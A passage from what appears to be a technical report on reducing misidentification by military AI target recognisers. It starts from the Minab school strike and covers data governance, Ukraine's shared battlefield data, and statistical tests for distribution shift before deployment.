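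Re-verification also takes time that a military may not have just before a war. If checking a site takes two hours, 1,000 sites take 2,000 hours, or five eight-hour days for 50 analysts. If the analysts have only two days, they can check 400. The commander must then either strike the other 600 on old information or leave them for later. Leaving them is a military risk, because the opponent may use them. But that risk is fairly low for a building that planners had not thought worth checking, and a fixed building can still be checked and struck the following week.

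American doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence behind a target, including new images and any disagreements about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether Centcom used this formal procedure. If the procedure had been compulsory, someone would have had to consider new images of Minab, but might still have missed the school in them.

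### Linked databases

Linking the analyst's tool to MIDB, the target database, could have exposed the mistake in 2019, seven years before the strike. No other control would have given as much warning for so little work, because an expert had already done the checking. At least two systems that analysts use to comment on images have historically not been connected to MIDB, and people familiar with them told Bloomberg that this still causes problems.

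Linking the databases might only have moved an unread remark from one to the other. Someone also has to be responsible for resolving the remark. For instance, a remark that a site may have changed could suspend the site's record until a second analyst has compared it with current evidence. Kaine's letter includes questions about what procedures exist for reporting such concerns and for reviewing targets afterwards.

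Another useful check would be to compare the target list with the no-strike list, the Pentagon's list of protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques. MIDB is the national database for both. A school on both lists would be an obvious conflict, but the comparison would miss any school that nobody had recorded as one. *Clarification*, an Associated Press notice (Madhani, Frankel and colleagues, 2026), confirms that a Pentagon office had been discussing how to update outdated no-strike lists.

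### Comparison with recent images and public listings

A program that compared images of Minab from 2013 and 2018 could have detected the new wall, the entrances and the sports field. A more recent image, from December 2025, appears to show people playing in the schoolyard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Xinhua article that relays CNN's reporting.

The US military has software for comparing images, but Albergotti's account suggests that staff use it too late. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people review the targets and send those with anomalies for computer analysis. A reviewer with only old information has little reason to suspect an anomaly. It would be safer to run the comparison on every site first and have people examine those that have changed.

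If the software flags 90% of the sites that have changed use and 20% of those that have not, then on the list of 1,000 ten-year-old records, 96 of them wrong, it would flag about 86 wrong records and 181 correct ones. Analysts would have to check 267 sites instead of 1,000, which would take about 530 hours instead of 2,000. About ten wrong records would remain on the list.

Both rates are invented. Snow or a new viewing angle could make the real rates worse, because a program that detects changes is as vulnerable to dataset shift as any other recogniser. It would also miss a barracks that had become a clinic if the outside of the building had not changed.

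Public listings can reveal changes of that kind. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, reported that the Minab school had its own website and had been online for years. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings. An automatic search for schools, clinics and places of worship near each set of coordinates could have flagged the site without satellite imagery. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that checks against services such as Google Maps might help, and the Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in June 2026.

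Listings can be wrong or give a slightly wrong location, so a match should lead to a human check, not automatic removal from the target list. A village school may have no website and no label on any map, so the software must not count a missing listing as evidence that a site is military, which would be a more dangerous mistake than trusting a wrong listing.

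## Specifying, collecting and documenting the data

An expiry rule requires someone to recheck a site before acting on an old label. Training data need similar care, but much of the work comes before anyone takes a picture. Data governance covers the rules, roles and records that determine how people specify, collect, label, share, update and withdraw data. The order matters because a developer who starts with whatever images are available may discover that the data lack a condition only when the system fails in it.

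### The operating domain

The first document to write defines the operating domain, which is the set of places, seasons, sensors, viewing angles and objects for which an authority approves a system. For the drone recogniser, it might specify one daylight camera, flown 100 to 300 metres above one region, with oblique or vertical views of tanks, military trucks and civilian vehicles on dry ground, mud or snow. Night flights, thermal cameras and other regions would then be outside the domain.

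Nobody could derive a collection plan from a phrase such as "battlefield conditions". In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" points out that spotting an attack drone at long range is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres. Tracking by heat at night differs from tracking by daylight camera. Each task needs its own training and evaluation.

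Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on specifying data. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to list the operating parameters, the range of each and how often different values are expected. A range alone is not enough, because a dataset could cover 100 to 300 metres with nearly every image taken at 300. EASA also separates completeness (the data cover the whole domain) from representativeness (the data are distributed like the cases in use). The two can conflict. If snow lies for two weeks a year, a representative dataset contains very little of it, perhaps too little to learn from. A developer can set a minimum number of examples for every condition and then use importance weights to estimate the overall error in use.

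### A coverage table

The developers next turn the domain into a table of conditions and count what the collection contains for each. The table below is an invented example that counts each vehicle once, however many frames it appears in. The developers require 400 vehicles in each cell, 300 for training and 100 for testing.

| View and ground | Tanks | Military trucks | Civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
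| Oblique, dry | 1,900 | 2,300 | 5,200 |
| Oblique, mud | 620 | 710 | 1,480 |
| Oblique, snow | 430 | 450 | 900 |
| Vertical, dry | 410 | 520 | 1,100 |
| Vertical, mud | 120 | 260 | 480 |
| Vertical, snow | 0 | 35 | 410 |

Although the collection contains 17,325 vehicles, four of its 18 cells are below the minimum, and it has no tanks seen from above in snow. An ordinary test set drawn from this collection could not reveal that gap, because it would have no such tanks either.

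The minimum for testing follows from the claim the developers want to make. If the recogniser gets all $n$ test vehicles in a cell right, they can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below $e$ once

$$(1-e)^n \le 0.05$$

For an error rate of 5%, $n$ is 59. With 93 vehicles, the claim would still hold if the recogniser made one mistake, so 100 is slightly more than enough to allow for one. No such formula gives the minimum number of training examples, but developers can train on increasing numbers of examples and see where accuracy in the cell levels off.

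A full grid soon becomes too large, as the 86,400 combinations in the earlier example showed. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions, which would take at least 720 combinations in that example. Checking pairs would have missed the worst gap in this collection, which has tanks from above, tanks in snow and vehicles from above in snow, but no tanks from above in snow. Developers need to count conditions together where physics suggests that they interact, as view, ground and vehicle type do.

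The row for vertical views in snow is also unbalanced, since 410 of its 445 vehicles (92%) are civilian. A model could learn that a vehicle seen from above in snow is probably civilian, much as the pneumonia model learned which hospital an X-ray came from. Adding more civilian vehicles to that row would strengthen the shortcut. A good table therefore needs both a minimum for each cell and a limit on how unequal the classes may be within a row.

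### New collection or a narrower approval

Suppose the developers decide to fill the empty cell. An army unit lends them ten tanks, and a drone crew photographs each one 40 times from above in snow. They now have 400 images, but pictures of the same tank are alike. If $m$ is the number of images per tank and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on images of the same tank, the effective number of independent examples is

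$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 400 images carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. More flights over the same tanks would barely help, because the effective number of images approaches 10/0.5 = 20 as $m$ grows. To support the claim of less than 5% error, the crew would need at least about 30 tanks. Simulated images could fill part of the training quota, but the crew would still need measured images for the test.

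If the developers can't find enough tanks before the snow melts, the approval has to shrink. The authority could approve the recogniser for oblique views on all three kinds of ground and for vertical views on dry ground only. Suppose 60% of the unit's images are vertical, and it flies over mud 20% of the time and over snow 25%. If the angle does not depend on the ground, the restriction excludes

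$$0.60 \times (0.20 + 0.25) = 27\%$$

of its images. That is a real cost, and the unit may reduce it by flying at an angle in winter. It can ask for a wider approval once the missing cells are full.

The restriction also has to take effect on the operator's screen. The drone records where its camera points, so software can withhold labels from vertical views. Recognising mud or snow is harder to automate, and a second classifier for the ground could also make mistakes. The operator could instead set the ground condition by hand before each flight.

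### Labelling rules and agreement

Before anyone labels the new images, the developers need written rules for ambiguous cases. The rules should say whether a tank with its turret blown off still counts as a tank, and how to label a civilian pickup with a machine gun on the back or a vehicle under a net with only its tracks showing. They should also allow "cannot tell", because an analyst who must choose a class will guess, and the model will be trained on that guess as if it were correct.

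Two analysts then label a sample independently. Raw agreement can flatter them when one class is common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, in which $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two analysts each call 100 of 1,000 vehicles military and agree on 900. Chance alone would produce agreement of $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 82\%$, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Although the analysts agree on 90% of the vehicles, when one says "military", the other agrees only half the time.

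Low agreement between the two analysts can mean that the rules are unclear, the images are too poor or the classes are badly chosen. Even when agreement is high, the labels may be wrong because both analysts share a false assumption. Mixing in some staged images of known vehicles is a useful check on the labels.

This work is expensive. Another National Guard developer, "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's difficulty is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data rather than enough raw footage. In his experience, good data and labels matter far more than a good model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and credited his system's performance partly to training on "millions" of videos. The two views are compatible if the additional videos show new conditions and someone labels them consistently.

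### Provenance and the split

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to them. In a CIGI paper, Afina and Grand-Clément write that this record should include who collected the data, why and how, who processed and stored them, whether anyone has sold them, which laws apply, who owns them and which models have already been trained on them.

Developers can easily overlook the need to record which models were trained on which images. If analysts find that one contractor labelled all wrecks as working tanks, the developers must be able to find those images and every model trained on them. Without that record, they might correct the dataset but leave the faulty model in service.

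The same paper cites AlgorithmWatch's 2020 finding that a Google image-labelling service identified a hand-held thermometer as a "gun" when the hand holding it was dark-skinned and as an "electronic device" when the hand was fair-skinned. One pair of pictures can't show how often this happens, but a military that bought such a model would struggle to look for the cause, or judge what else was wrong, without knowing where the training images came from.

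Developers should also set the split between training and test data before training starts, since randomly splitting similar images can greatly inflate scores. The simplest method is to assign each whole flight to either the training or the test set when its footage arrives, and to keep all pictures of the same vehicle in the same set. The coverage table should therefore require a minimum number of flights and places for each cell, because developers can't fairly split a cell whose tanks all come from one flight. Someone outside the development team should hold the test data, because a team that sees its score after every change will gradually tune the model to the test.

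The records need to be kept after the system is retired. *Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's report on a conference that UNIDIR held in March 2025, describes the end of a system's life as the stage that has received by far the least attention. After a unit stops using a system, investigators may still need its logs, and its training data may still be secret.

### Datasheets, standards and European law

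*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard form for much of this information, modelled on the datasheets that list the operating characteristics of electronic components. Its questions cover why the dataset was made, what it contains, how the data were collected, cleaned and labelled, what uses are suitable, how others can get it and who maintains it. For the drone recogniser, the answer about contents should state that the dataset has no overhead views of tanks in snow, and the answer about uses should rule out vertical views over snow. If the contents were described only as "17,325 vehicles in varied conditions", the form could be fully completed and still mislead readers.

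The ISO/IEC 5259 standards, published in 2024 and 2025, cover data quality for analytics and machine learning. Their five parts deal with terminology, quality measures, management requirements, the process of preparing data and governance by an organisation's leaders. The measures include balance, diversity and representativeness as well as the more familiar accuracy and completeness. The standards help buyers and developers use the same measures, but they cannot specify how many examples of tanks in snow are enough, because that depends on the task and on the harm an error would cause.

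Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these practices a legal duty for high-risk systems that learn from data. Developers must examine where the data came from, how people prepared and labelled them, what assumptions they rest on and what biases they may contain. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. This comes close to requiring a coverage table, though the Act doesn't prescribe one.

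The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Afina and Grand-Clément point out that the exclusion depends on how a system is used, so a military system also used for humanitarian relief or policing falls within the Act for that purpose. A maker of such a system would be wise to document its data from the start, since it may be impossible to find out years later who labelled what.

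Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 10 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

### Evidence that these practices reduce failures

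The evidence is good for some of the steps but thin for documentation. The German aircraft study supports collecting data that covers the conditions of use, and the brain scan study supports splitting data by person. A proper split can stop people from deploying a bad model, though it doesn't improve the model itself.

*Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) reports a small experiment in which 23 participants thought aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the study did not measure whether the resulting models failed less.

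No published study seems to show that armed forces with better data governance make fewer identification errors in the field. The CIGI paper lists the effect of data governance on military effectiveness among the questions that still need research, along with whether anyone can maintain it in an operation where speed is essential. Comparisons between organisations would be hard to interpret, since those that keep careful records probably test carefully too. A fairer test would be to give several teams the same budget for collecting images, ask half to use a coverage table, and compare their models on conditions that none of them had seen.

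Until someone runs such a test, the case for coverage tables and careful splits rests on a well-understood mechanism and related experiments. The case for long forms is weaker. They are worth filling in if they change a collection plan or an approval, but otherwise they may only create an impression of care.

### The Dutch model and national data strategies

Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry described one military's approach at the UNIDIR conference. According to Afina and Mannsperger's summary, data governance takes about 80% of the effort of making an AI system work. The figure is round, has no breakdown, and measures effort, not the number of errors prevented, but it agrees with what the Ukrainian developers found.

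The Netherlands leaves each command responsible for its own data within a central framework, reasoning that AI systems work in particular settings, such as land, sea or air, and that the people who use a system are best placed to govern its data. One example is a "digital twin" (a detailed computer model) of naval vessels. The main technical difficulty was deciding which data to include and how to weigh competing considerations before building the model.

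For the drone recogniser, the army command would know that its crews fly straight over their subjects in winter, which a central office might never learn. But someone above the commands has to define what counts as a military truck, or the army and the air force will build datasets that are each consistent but contradict each other when combined. Kot, Burling Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, report a similar problem in the US defence department, where different parts have developed their own vocabularies for data, and Army equipment and the Air Force's F-35 cannot share information effectively without intermediary systems.

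National strategies mostly deal with access. CIGI compared the Canadian, Dutch, British and American strategies and found security, accessibility and trust to be common themes. The seven American goals are for data to be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. None of the principles CIGI lists for the four countries mentions whether data represent the conditions of use. The collection in the table above could meet all seven American goals and still have no example of a tank seen from above in snow. The Dutch and American strategies, the two most recent, also acknowledge that policies are still needed on matters such as labelling.

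Kot and colleagues looked more specifically for policies on battlefield data. Of the eight countries in their summary, only Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had published policies that gave the state some control over such data, and only the American policies aimed to use the data to develop AI. The summary omits the Netherlands, so it does not cover all of NATO. Even the American policies are limited by weak rights to the data. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the department often could not access data from systems it subscribed to or had helped to build.

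Afina and Grand-Clément propose that each defence ministry appoint a chief AI data officer and assign clear responsibility for every dataset. They also propose agreements between ministries and companies that would set rules for exchanging data and prevent ministries from being locked into one supplier. Reviewers would deliberately look for faults in a dataset at several stages, or test it in an isolated environment before developers use it. Governments would share experience through a neutral forum such as the UN, and each region would adapt common standards to its own circumstances.

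These proposals are sensible, and clear ownership would probably have helped in Minab, where an analyst's remark reached nobody who could act on it. But the proposals are general and don't include a figure, which an officer responsible for a dataset needs in order to check it.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine is running the largest experiment in sharing military training data. In March 2026 its government adopted a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train models on footage from the war. The Ministry of Defence's announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, describes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. According to Military Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world-first move* (2026), front-line personnel supply the data and a central team combines it.

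The ministry centre that built DELTA, Ukraine's battle management system, also built the platform, Avengers Labs. The ministry reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that by August the platform held 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Companies must apply, and the ministry excludes some, including those with Russian owners or business interests.

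Britain signed an agreement for access to the Ukrainian data on 24 August. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes Britain as the platform's first international partner and says the data come from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and companies. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, reports that a defence source told Janes Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses.

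Five million frames works out at something like a hundred per flight, so the number of flights is a better guide to how much independent information the data contain. The ministry also says that a system trained on the data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It doesn't explain how it counted the targets that the system missed, and it gives no false alarm rate, so readers can't work out the system's precision.

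The published lists of contents name only military objects and soldiers, and MSTAR has the same limitation. Some of the footage almost certainly shows civilian vehicles, but developers can use them to measure false alarms only if somebody has labelled them.

Data from Ukraine can fill gaps that no Western army could fill at home, such as real damage, camouflage and mud on Russian vehicles. The data will fit other wars less well, but a coverage table for the new theatre would show which conditions the Ukrainian frames can cover.

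One British pilot project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects military bases from protesters and hostile intelligence gatherers. The British government suggests that airports, prisons and railways could use it later. Footsteps near a British base may not resemble those near a Ukrainian front line, and mistaking a walker for an intruder is a different kind of error from missing a soldier. Anyone relying on the sensor in Britain would first need to specify a new operating domain and collect local data.

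### Secrecy and the fitness of shared data

Shared footage can reveal where a unit operates, how it fights and what it chooses to attack. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine therefore anonymises the data and delays their release, and that British companies work inside a secure area from which they can't download the dataset. The platform also keeps partners out of DELTA's other databases. A deputy defence minister told Military Times that it follows American security standards and that large accounting firms audit it every year.

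These precautions are reasonable, but they can make the data harder to judge. If anonymising a frame removes its place and date, a developer can't fill in the region and season columns of a coverage table. If images are released after a delay, developers see the newest vehicles and modifications late. A company that cannot download the images depends on the platform for counts by season, angle and sensor. Ukraine could publish these counts in broad categories, such as "snow, vertical view", without revealing where any drone flew.

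The precautions do not remove every risk. In a commentary, *War as Training Data*, Wu (2026) warns that access for training may itself reveal operational patterns. Federated learning is one way to reduce exposure. Each unit trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the weight changes, so the images stay where they are. Afina and Mannsperger report that front-line forces already use it to train models without exposing their location. However, it makes labels harder to check because nobody at the centre sees the images.

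### Public or private curation

Kot and colleagues argue that the state should run such a collection. Battlefield data aren't used up when a company trains on them, and almost anyone present can record some. But they lose much of their value if an opponent gets them, so somebody must limit access. Economists call something that many can share but only members may use a club good, and the article proposes that defence ministries manage battlefield data as one.

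The article gives practical and ethical reasons. The public pays for military operations and for much of the equipment that records them, and the state must answer for how its weapons behave. A ministry can also combine data from many suppliers, set common standards and require every company to test on the shared data before it buys a system. Small companies without their own archives could then compete. To avoid a single huge store, the article recommends a federated arrangement in which each service keeps its own data under common rules.

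More battlefield data make AI more reliable only if they fill gaps in the existing data. If every supplier trains on the same shared pool of images and none of the images shows a tank from above in snow, all their systems may miss it, and comparing the systems will not reveal the problem. The ministry would also have to withhold some data from all the companies for the compulsory test, which would otherwise measure how well each model has memorized its training images.

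Companies object that sharing data could expose trade secrets and reduce their reason to invest. The article responds that they would gain access to a better pool of data at public expense. That should persuade a start-up, but the company with the largest archive would contribute the most data while benefiting least from the pool. It may demand payment, and the article accepts that public curation would already be costly at first. The article also says that comprehensive evidence is classified or otherwise unavailable to academics, so its forecast that the benefits will outweigh the cost is a judgement.

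Privacy is a harder objection because public control doesn't answer it. Battlefield data can include faces, fingerprints and the movements of civilians. Better analysis gives organisations a reason to collect more, which the authors call "data creep". They propose limits on what defence organisations may collect and a body to monitor compliance. A ministry that runs the collection and wants the data is badly placed to enforce those limits, so the monitoring body should be independent of it.

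Ukraine's Ministry of Defence built the Avengers Labs platform itself, while another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on Palantir's software. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes collections of visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones. By June 2026, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were training models in Brave1 Dataroom.

Valerii Markus, a Ukrainian serviceman, has asked what his country receives in return for data that others can turn into money and influence. Palantir told Al Jazeera that customers own and control their data and that it never uses or keeps them for its own purposes. According to IBTimes UK's *Palantir News* (2026), Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London argued that a company can benefit from processing data it doesn't own. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data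 Through Palantir Software* (2026) notes that the official releases do not identify who owns the datasets or whether Palantir can use them outside the platform. Palantir's assurance may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it against the contract.

Ownership would not end the dependence, because a ministry may own every frame and still be unable to move its labels, provenance records and coverage counts to another supplier's system. Afina and Mannsperger note that states have less control over their own AI when companies own the infrastructure the data pass through, citing the Netherlands as an example. Some European governments are already wary. In April 2026 Germany's military said it did not plan to give Palantir contracts for its military cloud for the time being, and in June France's prime minister said the domestic intelligence services would move away from the company. A practical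 safeguard is to keep a complete copy of the data and their records in an open format, and to rebuild the coverage table from it occasionally without the supplier's help.

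## Testing for shift before deployment

Good records show which conditions a collection covers, but developers still have to measure how a model performs when conditions change. They can do part of this with existing data by carefully choosing what to hold out of training. The rest requires new data from where the model will be used, which is usually scarce.

### Splits by place, date, sensor and vehicle

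In a grouped split, developers put all the images that share a property into either the training set or the test set. This prevents leakage, and the property they choose determines which kind of shift the test simulates.

| Group kept out of training | What the test measures | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Performance on new ground | A new season or sensor |
| Dates | Performance months later | A new place |
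| Sensors | Performance with another camera | New terrain or vehicles |
| Individual vehicles | Recognition of another tank of the same type | Anything all the vehicles had in common |

The method requires labelled images and reliable records of each property. Developers usually repeat the test with a different group left out each time, and they should report the worst result as well as the average. The number of groups limits what they can conclude. If a recogniser does well at five places, each left out in turn, it could still perform poorly at up to 45% of new places, at 95% confidence, even if the five were a random sample.

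Some collections are too narrow to split in the way a test for shift requires. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, count 17,096 images in the public MSTAR radar data but only 23 individual objects. Eleven are T-72s, three are BMP-2s, and the other nine types have one object each. Nobody can use these data to test whether a network would recognise a second BTR-70. The images also come from two sites, in Alabama and Florida, although the French simulation team had understood that they came from a single field. The collectors visited the sites 14 months apart, so splitting the images by site would also split them by date.

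The right split between training and test data depends on how the system will be used. A test on unseen places is too strict if a unit will always collect local images and retrain the system before it moves, but it is the most relevant test if the unit may have to move at short notice, before it can do this.

### A sealed test set held by the buyer

A buyer can collect and label its own test images, keep them from the supplier, run the supplier's model itself and report only whether it passed. Secrecy matters because repeated attempts weaken a test. If the test allows at most one error on 100 vehicles, a model with a true error rate of 5% has about a 4% chance of passing. If a supplier submits 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 53%. The buyer should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace any images it has used to explain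 a failure.

AdaptSAPS, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory posted in 2003, has a useful design for testing a system for shift before deployment. The suggested training set has only 72 images of a single T-72 tank and 72 of background. The system then goes through ten "missions" of 120 images each, in which the background, the share of targets and the look-alike objects change. Version 1.0 used MSTAR images that were already public, so it could not work as a sealed test, but a buyer could build the same missions from secret images.

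A buyer that keeps its test set hidden from the supplier still needs to check that the set is representative, using its own table of the populations and conditions the set covers. Because the supplier can't check the labels in a hidden set, an independent reviewer should examine any that are disputed.

### Simulated weather, blur and vibration

In perturbation testing, a program alters labelled test images step by step, and the testers record how quickly accuracy falls. A common formula for haze replaces the brightness $J$ of a point at distance $d$ with

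$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the haze and $\beta$ its density. The contrast between a tank and the ground shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$, so haze that halves the contrast at 300 metres leaves a quarter of it at 600. The testers increase $\beta$ until the detection rate drops below the required level, which gives a provisional limit on visibility for the operating domain.

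Testers can compare each altered image with its original, so they know what caused any loss of accuracy, unlike in the Air Force missile test. Combined alterations can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, so testers should also test some combinations, such as haze with blur.

Software can simulate only some of the conditions that degrade recognition. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, a guide to an open-source testing toolkit, lists 20 such conditions and gives a function for ten of them, including vibration, poor focus, droplets on the lens and haze. It gives none for clouds or for a viewing angle that differs from the training data, although it lists both as risks for drones and satellites. The haze function also covers falling snow, but not snow on the ground, which is probably what degraded the German aircraft networks' performance. Testers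 should compare the simulated images with at least a few real ones before they trust a limit derived from the simulation.

### Comparing test data with a trial sample

Before release, a unit can fly the drone where it plans to use it and collect a trial sample without labels. A two-sample test then estimates whether these images could have come from the same distribution as the test data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, so testers often compare the model's outputs. For each class, let $F_p(z)$ be the share of test images to which the model gives that class a probability of at most $z$, and let $F_q(z)$ be the same share for trial images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

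$$Z = \max_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

With $n$ test images, $m$ trial images and $K$ classes, the test reports a shift if $Z$ for any class exceeds roughly

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2K}{0.05}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below about 5%. For the vehicle recogniser's three classes, with 1,000 test images and 100 trial images, the limit is 0.16. Suppose the model gives "civilian vehicle" a probability of at most 0.1 on 50% of the test images but only 30% of the trial images. The gap is at least 0.20, so the test flags a shift. With only 30 trial images, the limit would be 0.29 and the test could miss the same gap.

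*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on small images of digits and objects, using simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The method above did best overall. It detected the following shares of shifts.

| Trial images | All shifts | Small shifts | Large shifts | Images of one class removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
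| 10 | 19% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% | 70% |

With 100 trial images, the best method missed more than half of the shifts, including nearly all of those in which one class became rarer. A unit that gets no warning from a sample this small therefore has little evidence that its data have not shifted.

A detected shift can also be harmless. In another experiment, a classifier was trained on images of 100 objects seen from one side, then given images of the same objects from the other side. The shift test clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. To judge harm, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to pick out the new images that looked least like the old ones, then compared the original classifier's answers on those images with the correct labels. This required a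 hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than checking the full sample. However, accuracy on these images can differ from accuracy on the full sample.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, later reproduced these detection rates to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then added artificial shifts to a table of 137.5 million rows from an online retailer. The best test on this data was maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar examples are within and between two datasets. It flagged 80.4% of the data with strong shifts and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the rest. The test was unreliable when the shift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

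The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged everything in that study because the table had columns resembling identification numbers, which differed between the samples even when nothing important had changed. The date and frame number would have the same effect in drone data, so testers should remove them before comparing samples.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) points out that much of the research still does not look for the shifts that change performance. Detectron, a method that *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends for samples of fewer than 100, does look for them. It trains extra classifiers to agree with the model on familiar data and disagree with it on the trial images. If they can easily disagree, the training data do not determine the right answers for those images. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves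 that a related method needs fewer examples as the loss in performance grows. This helps safety because larger losses are easier to detect, but small ones remain hard to find. Because both methods work without labels, neither can detect that a lorry has changed hands if its image has stayed the same.

The cause of a shift also matters. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the software that prepares the data. Drone images could be dark because they were taken at dusk or because the exposure setting was wrong, and only the setting can be repaired. The researchers reproduce each kind of change on older data with known labels to estimate its effect. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

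If analysts label some trial images, they can also estimate which kind of shift has occurred. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure each part of a shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The total splits in the same two ways as the joint distribution:

$$D(x,y) = D(x) + D(y \mid x) = D(y) + D(x \mid y)$$

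Under pure covariate shift, $D(y \mid x)$ is zero, and under pure prior shift, $D(x \mid y)$ is zero. The method assumes that everything in the trial sample could have occurred in the original data, so it fails when the trial includes a vehicle type missing from training.

### The option to answer "unknown"

A two-sample test assesses a whole batch of images, but a single unfamiliar vehicle has to be assessed individually. An open-set recogniser can do this by labelling an input "unknown". *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models* (Bapst, Tran and colleagues, 2017) divides inputs into known targets, other objects included in training, and kinds of object absent from training. The recognisers learned to recognise aircraft from computer-generated images and could reject many other objects in real photographs, but the researchers still needed some real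 images of the target to set the acceptance threshold.

The simplest rule rejects any image on which the model's confidence is low, but this fails when the model is confident about something unfamiliar. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested several rules on photographs of 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants. Their own method, EGUR-A, also checks whether the image resembles the training images of the predicted class. The last column below covers only unknown aircraft on which the model was at least 90% confident.

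| Rule | Known aircraft rejected | Confident unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 48% | 87% |
| Energy score | 22% | 98% |
| ViM | 84% | 3% |
| EGUR-A | 70% | 7% |

EGUR-A greatly reduced the most dangerous mistake, but it referred 70% of known aircraft to a person. When Chen and colleagues made the other published methods reject as many known aircraft, EGUR-A still accepted the fewest confident unknowns, although one of its two components did equally well alone on this dataset. A better image network did not help the simple rule. It raised the share of known aircraft correctly accepted from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of confident unknowns accepted from 48% to 87%.

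A recogniser that only has to separate tanks from lorries should do better than one that has to distinguish aircraft variants, which can be very hard to tell apart. Its developers can test how well it handles unknown vehicles by leaving several vehicle types out of training and then showing them to the system. However, the vehicle that causes trouble in the field may resemble none of the types they chose to leave out. The buyer should also check that analysts have time to review all the vehicles the system would pass to them.

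### Recalibration on trial data

Developers can use labelled trial images to adjust the model's confidence to local conditions. If only the class frequencies have changed, they can use the prior shift formula. If the images themselves have changed, they can fit a new temperature $T$ to the trial labels, which takes far fewer labels than retraining because $T$ is a single number.

Temperature scaling never changes which class gets the highest score, so it can bring a poor recogniser's confidence closer to its accuracy but can't make it more accurate. A single temperature $T$ fitted to a mixture of oblique and vertical views may also leave the model underconfident on one and overconfident on the other.

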